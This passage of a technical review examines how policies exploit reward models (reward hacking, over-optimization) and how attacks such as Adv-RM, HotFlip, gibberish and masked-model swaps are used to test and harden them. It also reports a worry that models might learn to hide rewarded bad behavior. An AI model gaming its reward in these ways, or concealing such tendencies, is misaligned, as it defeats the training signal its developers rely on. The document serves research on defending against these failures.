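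In a typical experiment, the policy optimizes the defended score. The developer freezes the reward model, along with any ensemble or correction in the defense, and uses the resulting score in every policy update. Two common choices weaken the test. A KL penalty can keep the policy from adopting a high-scoring exploit far from its starting point. In best-of-n selection, the defended model is only used to choose among responses sampled from the starting policy, so the candidates never adapt to the defense.

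The reward model is also usually fixed before the policy trains against it, which is the right order for an adaptive test. But a team may run several policies, adjust the reward model after each run, and report only the last one. The team has then used the same policy set-up for both development and testing.

PGD also met both conditions when researchers ran it against a finished image defense, and it still missed many errors. An adaptive attack must also use knowledge of the defense. A policy learns from the defended scores, but the people training it often take the algorithm, the penalty and the number of steps from earlier work, much as defenders of image classifiers reused PGD. So the argument depends on whether the search is strong enough.

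### Three times past the best point

Bukharin and colleagues compared their purpose-built attack, Adv-RM, with ordinary policy training as a baseline. In their synthetic set-up, the policy performed best after 50 training steps. They continued training it to 150 steps and used its responses as attacks on the reward model. These attacks succeeded on 7.59% of the test prompts (standard error 2.34 percentage points), while Adv-RM succeeded on 100%.

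Training Adv-RM's attacker took about as long as a conventional policy run, so computing time doesn't explain the gap. But the attacker was rewarded for bad responses and had four tries per prompt, whereas ordinary training doesn't reward a response for being bad, so the policy improves its answers wherever that raises the score.

An ordinary training run tests a reward model only for uses that resemble that run. The 7.59% figure is therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer who plans a 150-step run with a similar policy. But for every test prompt, a search found a bad response that the same reward model overrated. A developer who starts from a different policy, trains for longer, or uses the reward model to filter web text could run into errors that the 150-step run came nowhere near.

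A more capable policy might search better, but the one direct comparison found little difference. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and expected the larger one to over-optimize substantially faster. Instead, both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward. Both policies are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the models developers train now.

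### Process reward models under increasing pressure

Ordinary training did far more damage in the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, who tested process reward models at three levels of pressure. At the lowest level they edited existing solutions to mathematical problems without any search. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact: rephrasing, adding words, removing words, and reordering within a step. These changed the average score by at most 0.04. Four others should have made the score collapse, but often didn't:

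| Edit | Skywork 7B: mean change | Qwen 7B: mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Unrelated question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |

The paper's description doesn't quite match these averages. It says that Skywork reliably penalizes a solution to an unrelated question and that Qwen mostly doesn't, yet Qwen has the larger average drop.

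The attack with optimized tokens, the middle level, worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model but not on Qwen. Its effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was in between, with an increase from 0.287 to 0.352 at best.

At the highest level, they trained a policy with GRPO, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. Nothing in the training was designed to fool the reward model. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines two runs. Against the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. Against Qwen, the policy earned the full reward with its one empty sentence and solved no problems.

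To measure how much of the policy's gain against Skywork came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, so the drop probably isn't a side effect of rewording. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it can hardly reflect much correct mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems was so low.

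Ordinary training was much weaker than Adv-RM, but it exposed weaknesses in Qwen that the token attack had missed, so it can be a stronger test than an attack designed by hand.

Task difficulty may explain much of the difference. Tiwari and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. The Adv-RM baseline used an 8-billion-parameter chat model, which could earn higher scores by writing better answers. If this explanation is right, a tester can make policy training a harsher test by choosing tasks that are too hard for the policy. The difficulty of the problems also limits what the experiment can show about harm, because accuracy had very little room to fall and a stronger policy might have earned its reward by solving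 them.

### KL divergence as the attack budget

The errors a training run can reach depend on how far the policy moves from its starting point. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain evasive answer once in 10,000 responses. A policy that always writes it has moved $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, while one that writes it half the time and otherwise answers as before has moved only 3.9.

Always writing gibberish requires a far larger KL divergence from the starting policy. If a text has 2,000 tokens and the starting policy gives each a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that always writes that text diverges by about 18,400 nats. A policy that stays within 20 nats could write it at most about once in a thousand responses. This is a good argument for ordinary training as a test, since errors beyond the KL limit of every planned run can't spoil those runs.

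However, the budget is an average over prompts. A policy that always gives the evasive answer on 1% of prompts and doesn't change on the rest has an average KL divergence of only 0.09 nats. A small average therefore doesn't rule out complete failure on a rare type of question.

Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with a budget of $K$ nats for moving away from a starting policy that ignores the rewards can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. That is two standard deviations for 2 nats and four for 8 nats. The same inequality limits how much the policy can raise the reward model's average error, provided the errors on the starting policy's responses are also normally distributed. They probably aren't, because the reward model may overrate a few rare responses, the ones an attacker looks for, by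 far more than a normal distribution would predict.

For best-of-n selection, researchers usually compute the budget as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 5.93 for 1,024. The derivation replaces each response with its rank $u$ among the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random response is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies that response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The logarithm of this factor is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, which gives the formula.

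The derivation assumes that the same response is almost never sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples the model draws, selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.93 nats for 1,024 samples and keeps growing as more are drawn.

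The formula is usually close for long responses. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so with 16 samples and no response more likely than one in a million, it is below 0.0005 nats. But chat models sometimes repeat the same short refusal, and then the formula can be too high. If the reward model scores a refusal highest and that refusal has a starting probability of 1%, choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats, compared with 5.9 by the formula.

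### The over-optimization curves and what followed

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against this budget in 2022. Besides the parabola for best-of-n, they fitted a second curve to reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence at the peak is about 14% of the divergence at which all the gain has disappeared, compared with 25% for the parabola. The curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Fitting reward models of different sizes required changing only $b$, which varied smoothly enough with size to predict the peak.

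Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning increase KL divergence from the starting policy very differently. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy, and each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. If a reward model holds up under best-of-1,024 sampling, it has been tested to 5.93 nats, but that figure can't simply be converted into nats of reinforcement learning.

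The fall in gold reward also implies that some of the reward model's errors are not independent, normally distributed noise, and that the optimization found them. If the score were the gold reward plus such noise, with the same variance as the gold reward, selecting for high scores would select partly for noise. The gold reward would then rise only half as fast as the score, but it would never fall.

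*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ did about equally well, so the evidence for the exact shape is weak. Correcting the training objective for length didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

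The effect of the amount of preference data took longer to establish. Gao and colleagues saw almost no improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and better results with more, but they found no simple law relating the two. Aouad and colleagues later tested up to 300,000 comparisons. Their law, in which the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99% of the variation. Their upper limit applies however the comparisons are used, so in their theoretical model a better way of training the reward model could not raise it. In that model, though, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models do generalize.

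### When extra search cost counts as robustness

Athalye and colleagues hold that slowing an attack doesn't make a defense more robust, and that it is meaningless to limit an attacker to, say, fewer than several thousand iterations. This makes sense when the attacker is an outsider who can rent more computers. In reward-model training, the developer is the defender but also sets the attacker's budget, because the developer owns the policy, chooses the penalty and decides when to stop. If an exploit takes 150 steps to emerge and the developer stops after 100, the policy never learns it.

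By this standard, Bukharin and colleagues achieved a real gain by retraining reward models on the exploits Adv-RM found. Policies trained against the new models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps.

A count of steps can mislead, however. Suppose a developer divides every score by three and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This has the same effect as tripling the penalty. The policy ends up closer to its starting point, and reward hacking may disappear from a run of the usual length. But the reward model ranks all responses as before, and the policy also misses some of the real improvement. Slowing the search helps only if exploits become harder to find relative to good answers. A tester can check this by comparing the highest gold reward that policies reach with each reward model. If a change only slows the search, gold reward peaks later but no higher.

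In the synthetic experiments, where Bukharin and colleagues could measure the gold reward, its peak rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came later, when the gold reward held up better under continued training. This is still useful in a real run, where the developer can't measure the gold reward and so can't stop exactly at the peak. If the decline is slow, less of the gold reward is lost by stopping late.

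The budget also doesn't stay fixed. If a developer publishes the reward model, other people may train against it for longer or add best-of-n selection to a trained policy. The starting policy can change too. If examples of an exploit spread on the web and enter the training data of the next language model, that model may produce the exploit once in 100 responses instead of once in 10,000. Always using the exploit then takes 4.6 nats instead of 9.2, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

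Making an attacker search for longer can be a legitimate defense. Most encryption is secure because trying every key would take longer than any attacker could wait, whereas an attacker can overcome a threefold increase in search with a longer training run. A developer can reasonably count the extra search as robustness in a claim that states the budget, such as "the gold reward doesn't fall within 20 nats of reinforcement learning from this starting policy", but not in a claim that the reward model is robust in general.

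### Can human feedback repair the reward model in time?

A developer can use the extra time to repair the reward model. In online RLHF, people keep judging new responses from the current policy, and the developer uses their judgements to update the reward model as training continues. In a 2023 online debate with Adam Gleave, a commenter argued that standard online RLHF therefore doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model. On this view, when the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears among the responses that people judge, and their judgements correct the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate on average for the current policy's responses. A fragile reward model would require extra human labels, and the commenter had the impression that larger models make better use of labels.

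Gleave accepted much of this. He agreed that if the policy is the final product, the reward model doesn't need to be robust, as long as the feedback has produced a good policy. But he thought this could require an enormous number of labels. A reward model might generalize from a few corrections, or people might have to correct most exploits one by one, in which case the developer might as well train the policy directly on human judgements. Models had remained very vulnerable even after explicit adversarial training, and he saw no reason why the accidental version in RLHF should do better.

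He was most worried about training that goes beyond human performance. He suggested that today's feedback mainly brings out abilities a language model already has. Teaching it new ones would take many more steps, and the policy might exploit the reward model before people could label enough responses to prevent it. The commenter doubted that such training would be needed, because a model that predicts human writing well enough may already be more capable than the people who wrote it.

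Under the law that Aouad and colleagues found, the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with the KL budget, which seems to support Gleave. But their proof assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any information about the rewards. Online feedback breaks this assumption because people judge responses that earlier feedback has shaped, so it could need far fewer comparisons than the law implies. The experiments with Adv-RM and with process reward models don't settle the matter either, because neither updated the reward model with new human judgements during a policy run.

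The two also disagreed about the harm. The commenter expected reward hacking to show up early and only make the product worse, which would give companies a strong reason to fix it. Gleave feared that rewarding bad behavior even briefly could create a tendency toward it, and that later training would teach the model to hide this tendency instead of removing it. When the commenter proposed direct preference optimization, a direct alignment method, to avoid the problem, Gleave guessed that reward hacking would continue in a less visible form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later measured over-optimization in such methods, which is consistent with his guess.

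Gleave also suggested a procedure in which ordinary training attacks the reward model before its scores have any lasting effect:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Have people judge the responses of the trained policy, and update the reward model with their judgements.
3. Return the policy to its last saved version, and repeat the training with the updated reward model.
4. Keep the newly trained policy only once people agree with the reward model's scores.

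The policy that learned an exploit is discarded, but the correction stays in the reward model. Gleave expected this to need many more samples than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the slowdown to measure the harm from the lack of robustness.

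## Adversarial training and attacks it was not trained on

Adversarial training lets a developer look for a reward model's errors without waiting for a policy run to expose them. The developer searches for inputs that fool the model, trains the model on them with the correct labels, and repeats the search on the updated model. Among image-classifier defenses that lack a proof of robustness, adversarial training has held up best, but it protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

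### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes a classifier's average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\delta$ for a change to the image's $N$ pixel values. The inner maximization is an attack and the outer minimization is training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers run PGD on each batch of images and update the weights using the altered images it produces.

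Suppose an attacker could alter an image in only three ways, with losses of 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9. The first search finds the second alteration, which has the highest loss. Training on it lowers its loss to 0.5 but happens to raise the third alteration's loss to 1.2, so the next search finds the third. A fixed set of adversarial examples generated at the start would not have included it.

An adversarially trained classifier is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no rounding step, random component or long loop that would spoil the gradient, so PGD remains a meaningful test. Athalye and colleagues fooled the best-known adversarially trained classifier on some images, as expected if its gradients were useful, but could not reduce its accuracy below the reported 47%.

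The method is also limited because the loss in the formula includes only changes from the permitted set. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on small changes to each pixel gives limited protection when the attacker's limit is measured in another way. The inner search must also be strong, or a better attack will defeat the trained model, as happened with thermometer encoding.

For a reward model, the same idea becomes

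$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y'\in A(x)} -\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w)-R_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of bad responses that the search can produce for prompt $x$. With images, a distance limit defines the permitted set. No formula picks out all bad responses to a prompt, so the developer's choice of attack determines what the reward model learns to resist.

### Two rounds of Adv-RM

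Bukharin and colleagues trained a reward model on whole responses written by Adv-RM's attacking policy. Each exploit became the rejected response in a new preference pair. The chosen response came from the starting policy and had an above-average score from the reward model. They used no human labels for these pairs because the attack succeeded so often that they could assume its responses were bad.

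They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the exploits they found, and trained again. They stopped after two rounds, writing that "our attack procedure is no longer successful".

The hardened reward models let policies train two to three times as long before declining, and their accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Bukharin and colleagues also compared them with two kinds of ensemble and with RRM, a simpler method that adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts. RRM did well, but training with Adv-RM's models was more stable. The comparison with RRM is better evidence for the value of searching for adversarial responses than the comparison with ordinary training, because RRM's random responses take almost no effort to produce.

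Two rounds of Adv-RM's search triple the computing time, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. An ordinary run uses 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 for an attacking policy and 32 for a new reward model. The total appears to leave out the second reward model that the attack needs.

The stopping rule is a better test than replaying old exploits, because the attacker trains against each new reward model. When the attacker fails, the developer learns that this attack recipe, with this amount of training, no longer finds exploits. But adversarial training was meant to produce this result, and the recipe didn't change in response to the defense, so the repaired model should still be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

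Errors could remain for several reasons. Adv-RM misses any exploit that fools both of its reward models. Its attacker starts as a fluent chat model, so it may never produce some kinds of text. Each attacker may also find only a few kinds of exploit. Bukharin and colleagues found that policies did worse with many more than 1,000 added pairs, and suspected that the exploits were too similar. If so, two rounds may have corrected only a few weaknesses.

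Apart from ordinary policy training, the only attack the Adv-RM paper reports against its hardened models is Adv-RM itself. The paper relies on DeepSeek-R1 alone to judge whether that attack succeeded, but a judge can miss exploits too. Further rounds of adversarial training hardly improved the policies, which was a separate, practical reason to stop.

### Five training methods against four attacks

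Tamber and colleagues tested how far protection extends beyond the attack used in training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model in the usual way and compared it with versions hardened by five methods:

- **Scrambling** inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words.
- **HotFlip** swaps tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the score.
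- **Injection** inserts an unrelated sentence.
- **PGD** shifts the embeddings of the prompt and response a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss.
- **Paraphrasing** has another language model reword the response.

In the first three methods, training penalizes any increase in score that the alteration causes. If $\tilde y$ is the altered version of response $y$, the extra loss is

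$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(x,\tilde y)-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the training. An alteration that raises the score from 1.0 to 1.5 adds $0.25w$, and one that lowers it adds nothing. PGD training adds the ordinary preference loss computed on the shifted embeddings. Paraphrasing training penalizes the squared difference between the two scores in either direction. A combined method uses everything except paraphrasing, which had helped little.

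Each attack used in training makes one quick alteration. Three of the four test attacks (scrambling, HotFlip and swaps suggested by a masked language model) use the full beam search, with 256 versions per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. Each search looks for a version of a rejected response that scores higher than the chosen one, and the test covers three rejected responses to each of 100 prompts. No training method used the masked model's swaps, so they test protection against a new attack. The fourth attack inserts random sentences into chosen responses, without a search.

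The table gives success rates for medium-strength training, the setting with the lowest loss on held-out preference data. The numbers in brackets are average steps, counting each failure as 512 steps.

| Training | Scrambling | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| Scrambling | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
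| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

Combined training reduced the number of successful HotFlip attacks from 286 out of 300 to 194, but it reduced successful attacks using the masked model's swaps only from 298 to 291. Protection carried over between scrambling and HotFlip. At the highest strength, training on HotFlip reduced scrambling's success rate to 30.3%, almost as low as the 29.7% achieved by training on scrambling itself. The masked model's swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time against the same HotFlip-trained model.

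Scrambling and HotFlip turn text into nonsense, while the masked model's swaps usually leave it readable. The reward models may therefore have learned mainly to stop rewarding nonsense. Some of the readable swaps may also have been real improvements.

Injection training almost entirely stopped inserted sentences from succeeding, but this test is much weaker than the others. The tester used sentences that hadn't appeared in training, but inserted them in the same ways and didn't search for effective ones. If every sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, an attacker who tried 100 sentences on one response would succeed 90% of the time. If the chance were 0.03%, the attacker would succeed 3% of the time with 100 sentences and 95% of the time with 10,000. Real chances surely vary between responses, so these figures only illustrate how much a search could matter.

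PGD training, a standard way to make language models more robust, protected less against swaps than injection training did. At both the lowest and highest strengths, it also raised the success rate of inserted sentences to about 4%.

None of this training reduced accuracy much. On two public tests of preference accuracy, the undefended model averaged 63.3% and the model with combined training averaged 62.9%.

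Training on more preference data may make a reward model as robust as adversarial training does. Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, no adversarial examples. The 3-billion-parameter version starts from the same Llama model as their own reward model. Masked-model swaps succeeded against it 89.7% of the time and took 180 steps on average, compared with 97.0% and 83.1 steps against their model after combined training. All four attacks fooled the 8-billion-parameter version more easily than the 3-billion one.

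### How the attack budget changes the result

An appendix to the paper measures how much a small attack budget makes a defense look stronger than it is. It tests a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a search query, with and without strong scrambling training. An attack succeeds if scrambling makes an irrelevant passage rank first.

| Versions per step and maximum steps | No adversarial training | Scrambling training |
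|---|---|---|
| 64 versions, 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 versions, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to prevent seven out of eight attacks that would otherwise succeed with the smaller budget, but it prevents only about one in five with the larger one. Reporting only the first row could make the retriever look almost fully protected.

A large budget can also hide a real improvement. When almost every attack succeeds, success rates can't differ much, so Tamber and colleagues warn against reading their high rates as a sign that the training failed. The number of steps is more informative. For masked-model swaps, the average rose from 48.6 to 83.1 under combined training, partly because each of the few extra failures counted as 512 steps. Among successful attacks alone, it rose from about 45 to about 70.

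Combined training therefore made the search roughly 50% longer. A tester who stopped after 50 steps would probably have reported a much larger drop in success. Whether the added steps count as robustness depends on whether the developer controls how many steps the attacker can run. An outsider who wants to push a bad response past a published reward model can easily run another 25.

### An attack without gradients does better

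After combined training, masked-model swaps succeeded 97.0% of the time and HotFlip 64.7%, although only HotFlip uses the gradient. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a sign of masked gradients when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, and HotFlip training could plausibly cause masking. It penalizes score increases from swaps chosen using the gradient. That penalty falls if the reward model stops overrating those swaps, or if its gradient changes so that HotFlip chooses harmless ones. Athalye and colleagues mention earlier image classifiers whose gradients came to point the wrong way because of training.

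However, the two attacks also choose from different candidates. The masked model proposes words that fit the context, and a reward model may be more likely to overrate readable text. The masked model's swaps had already done slightly better than HotFlip against the undefended reward model. Against the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, which had no known adversarial training, they succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for HotFlip. That 21-point gap makes the 32-point gap after combined training much less suspicious.

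Differences in the candidates can't explain the whole effect. Tamber and colleagues also tested rerankers, models that sort the passages a retriever has found. HotFlip initially succeeded against these 97.9% of the time, and the masked model's swaps 93.8%. After HotFlip training the order reversed, to 88.3% and 91.4%, although both attacks still drew on the same kinds of candidates. The training must have weakened HotFlip in particular, either by correcting the errors it exploits or by making them harder for it to find.

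Scrambling provides the best evidence that HotFlip training corrected real errors. It uses only scores, so gradient masking alone would not have reduced its success, yet strong HotFlip training cut its success rate against reward models from 93.3% to 30.3%. The reward models probably became more robust to nonsensical edits but stayed vulnerable to readable ones, though their gradients may also have become less useful.

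To measure the masking directly, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary at one position in a response and compare the true change in score with the change the gradient predicted. For a Llama model this takes about 128,000 evaluations, roughly as many as one full beam search. If the gradient ranked the most effective swaps much lower after HotFlip training than before, the training would have masked the gradient. A check that needs less compute would use the undefended model's gradient to propose swaps and the hardened model's score to choose among them. If this attack did much better than ordinary HotFlip, the hardened model would have errors that its own gradient does not reveal.

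### Modest gains for the policy

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against their reward models. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair of responses presented in both orders.

The gains were statistically significant but small. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on the medium-strength combined reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained on the undefended reward model, lost 42.6% and tied the rest. Its average advantage was 0.07 on a scale from −2 to 2. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1%, lost 39.9% and had an average advantage of 0.10.

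Better accuracy could explain part of this, because the 8-billion-parameter reward model with medium-strength training was also more accurate than the undefended one (67.8% compared with 66.9%). Tamber and colleagues counter that explanation with the high-strength version, which had a slightly worse loss on held-out data than the undefended model. The policy trained on it still did about as well as the policy trained on the medium-strength version.

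The policies trained on hardened reward models also stayed closer to the starting policy, which Tamber and colleagues interpret as a sign of less reward hacking. But a policy can also stay close because it learns less, and they didn't track a gold reward during training. The policy trained on the undefended reward model still beat the starting policy by 55.5% to 39.2%, so hacking hadn't ruined it. The experiment is stronger evidence that hardening produced somewhat better policies than that it reduced hacking.

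The attack results also come from smaller reward models than the ones used to train the judged policies, with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Tamber and colleagues give no attack results for high-strength combined training at either size.

### Tests by other groups

Keyword searches in October 2026 found no attack by another group on either set of hardened reward models, though they could have missed one. Later work has extended the search to other kinds of text and other defenses.

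The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues searches text that Adv-RM's fluent attacker would almost never write. Among Llama-based models, it fooled the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 most thoroughly. Tamber and colleagues found that editing attacks took about twice as many steps on that model as on their own undefended model, so having some resistance to edits did not protect it against gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on such gibberish as future work. Training against scrambled text might already help, but a response made entirely of gibberish is very different from one with a few misplaced letters.

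In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one policy, the Hacker, learns to exploit a fixed reward model, while a second model, the Auditor, learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An Auditor trained on one problem, such as flattery, excessive length or gaming of coding tasks, also helped suppress the others. Exploits may therefore have something in common inside the reward model even when the texts look different. This is transfer between kinds of misbehavior, so it doesn't settle whether an Auditor would also recognize exploits found by a different search method.

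Bukharin and colleagues didn't try masked-model swaps on their hardened models, and Tamber and colleagues didn't train an Adv-RM-style attacking policy against theirs. The two teams could test each other's defenses with fairly little compute. Training such a policy takes about 190 GPU-hours, and HotFlip, the slowest of the editing attacks, takes about 24 hours on a single GPU for each reward model.

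## Evaluation checklists, item by item, for reward models

By early 2019, most published defenses for image classifiers had failed, often because of mistakes that earlier teams had also made. Carlini and colleagues collected these mistakes in a checklist in their guide to testing defenses. Most of its items also apply to reward models, though several need to be adapted.

### The checklist and its warning

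Carlini and colleagues included an item in their checklist only if it would have exposed the flaw in several failed evaluations they knew of. They listed the most serious flaws first, such as a missing threat model or the lack of an adaptive attack, then common pitfalls and checks for special cases.

They also warned that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could satisfy every item, while the best-known adversarially trained classifier, one of the strongest defenses of the time, fails some. The first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly.

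The warning proved justified. The list calls for an adaptive attack, and almost all of the defense papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 had included one. They still broke the defenses, using attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

The table translates the main items.

| For images | For a reward model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and may change, usually with a limit on pixel changes | Also state who judges that a response is bad, and set a budget in edits, queries, training steps or KL divergence | Altered |
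| Design an attack for the finished defense and run it on the whole system | The same, including any filter, ensemble or clipping of scores | Unchanged |
| Test with attacks that the defender didn't use in training | The same, with other kinds of text as well as other search methods | Unchanged |
| Plot success against the permitted change, and add steps until they no longer help | Plot success or gold reward against the budget until the curve levels off | Altered |
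| An attack with no limit must succeed 100% of the time | A search that may write anything, including good answers, must always outscore the reference | Altered |
| For an attack with no limit, report the average size of the change | A response written from scratch has no original to compare it with | Not at all, except that a tester can count edits |
| Gradient-free attacks should do worse than gradient-based ones | Gradient-free attacks on text can do better even without a defense | Altered, as a weaker warning sign |
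| Random search should not find errors that the attack misses | Sample from the starting policy, because random tokens rarely score well | Altered |
| Average over the randomness of a randomized defense | Score each response several times if the judge samples its reasoning | Unchanged |
| Count the best attack on each image | Count the best attack on each prompt | Unchanged |
| Release the code and the trained classifier | Release the reward model, the attack code, the successful responses and the judge's instructions | Unchanged, with more to release |

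### Items that need more than a new name

An attacker who can change pixels without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an unlimited attack that fails against a classifier must be faulty. The same isn't true for reward models, because a reward model without errors would never score a bad response above a good one. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack nearly always succeeded, but a better reward model could resist it.

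A tester can restore the guarantee that every prompt has a solution by dropping the requirement that the response be bad. They choose prompts for which some known response already outscores the reference answer, then let the search rewrite a poor response completely. A success rate below 100% then points to a weak search. This check needs no judge, but it provides no information about the reward model's errors.

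Carlini and colleagues recommend testing whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and checking that success doesn't rise. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and mention a case that required a million. For a reward model, the effect of doubling depends on the method. Doubling the number of samples in best-of-n selection adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, while doubling the steps of reinforcement learning without a penalty roughly quadruples the divergence. A best-of-n curve can therefore look flat between 512 and 1,024 samples because the divergence has hardly grown.

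Random search is a poor way to find rare errors. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Random search is more useful as a control on the main attack, and they suggest a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images. For a reward model, the tester can draw responses from the starting policy and score as many as the attack did.

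Carlini and colleagues advise attacking a randomized defense with the randomness switched off first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester can turn the randomness back on gradually. For a judge that samples its reasoning, the tester can fix the random seed so that the same response always gets the same score.

Releasing the code and the model saves other researchers a lot of work. The team that attacked the nine ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them, and Carlini and colleagues counted only about one paper re-examining old defenses for every ten proposing new ones. Tamber and colleagues released their code and hardened models. For reward models, releasing the responses from successful attacks also matters, because other people can then judge whether those responses really are bad.

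Carlini and colleagues let a defense rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries, as with an encryption key. A reward model is hard to replace, and a policy can learn its weaknesses from scores alone, so keeping it secret gives little protection during training.

### Planting an error and looking for it

All these checks look for signs that an attack is weak. A more direct approach is to give the attack a model with a known error. The 2019 checklist recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a standard test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compare the evaluation of a defense to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject because of a mistake without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a failed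 test discredits the evaluation even if the defense works.

For each image, the test runs as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
2. Create 999 altered copies of the image well inside the permitted range, and one copy in which every pixel changes by the full permitted amount.
3. Train a new last layer to separate that one copy from the original and the 999 others. Skip the image if it can't separate them perfectly.
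4. Run the original attack on this new two-class classifier, starting from the unaltered image. The copy with the full change is an adversarial example by construction, so a strong enough attack should find it or another one.
5. Try about as many random alterations as the attack tried, to see how easy the task is.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does much better than random search. Zimmermann and colleagues set the difficulty by starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does about as well, the test has not shown that the attack is strong.

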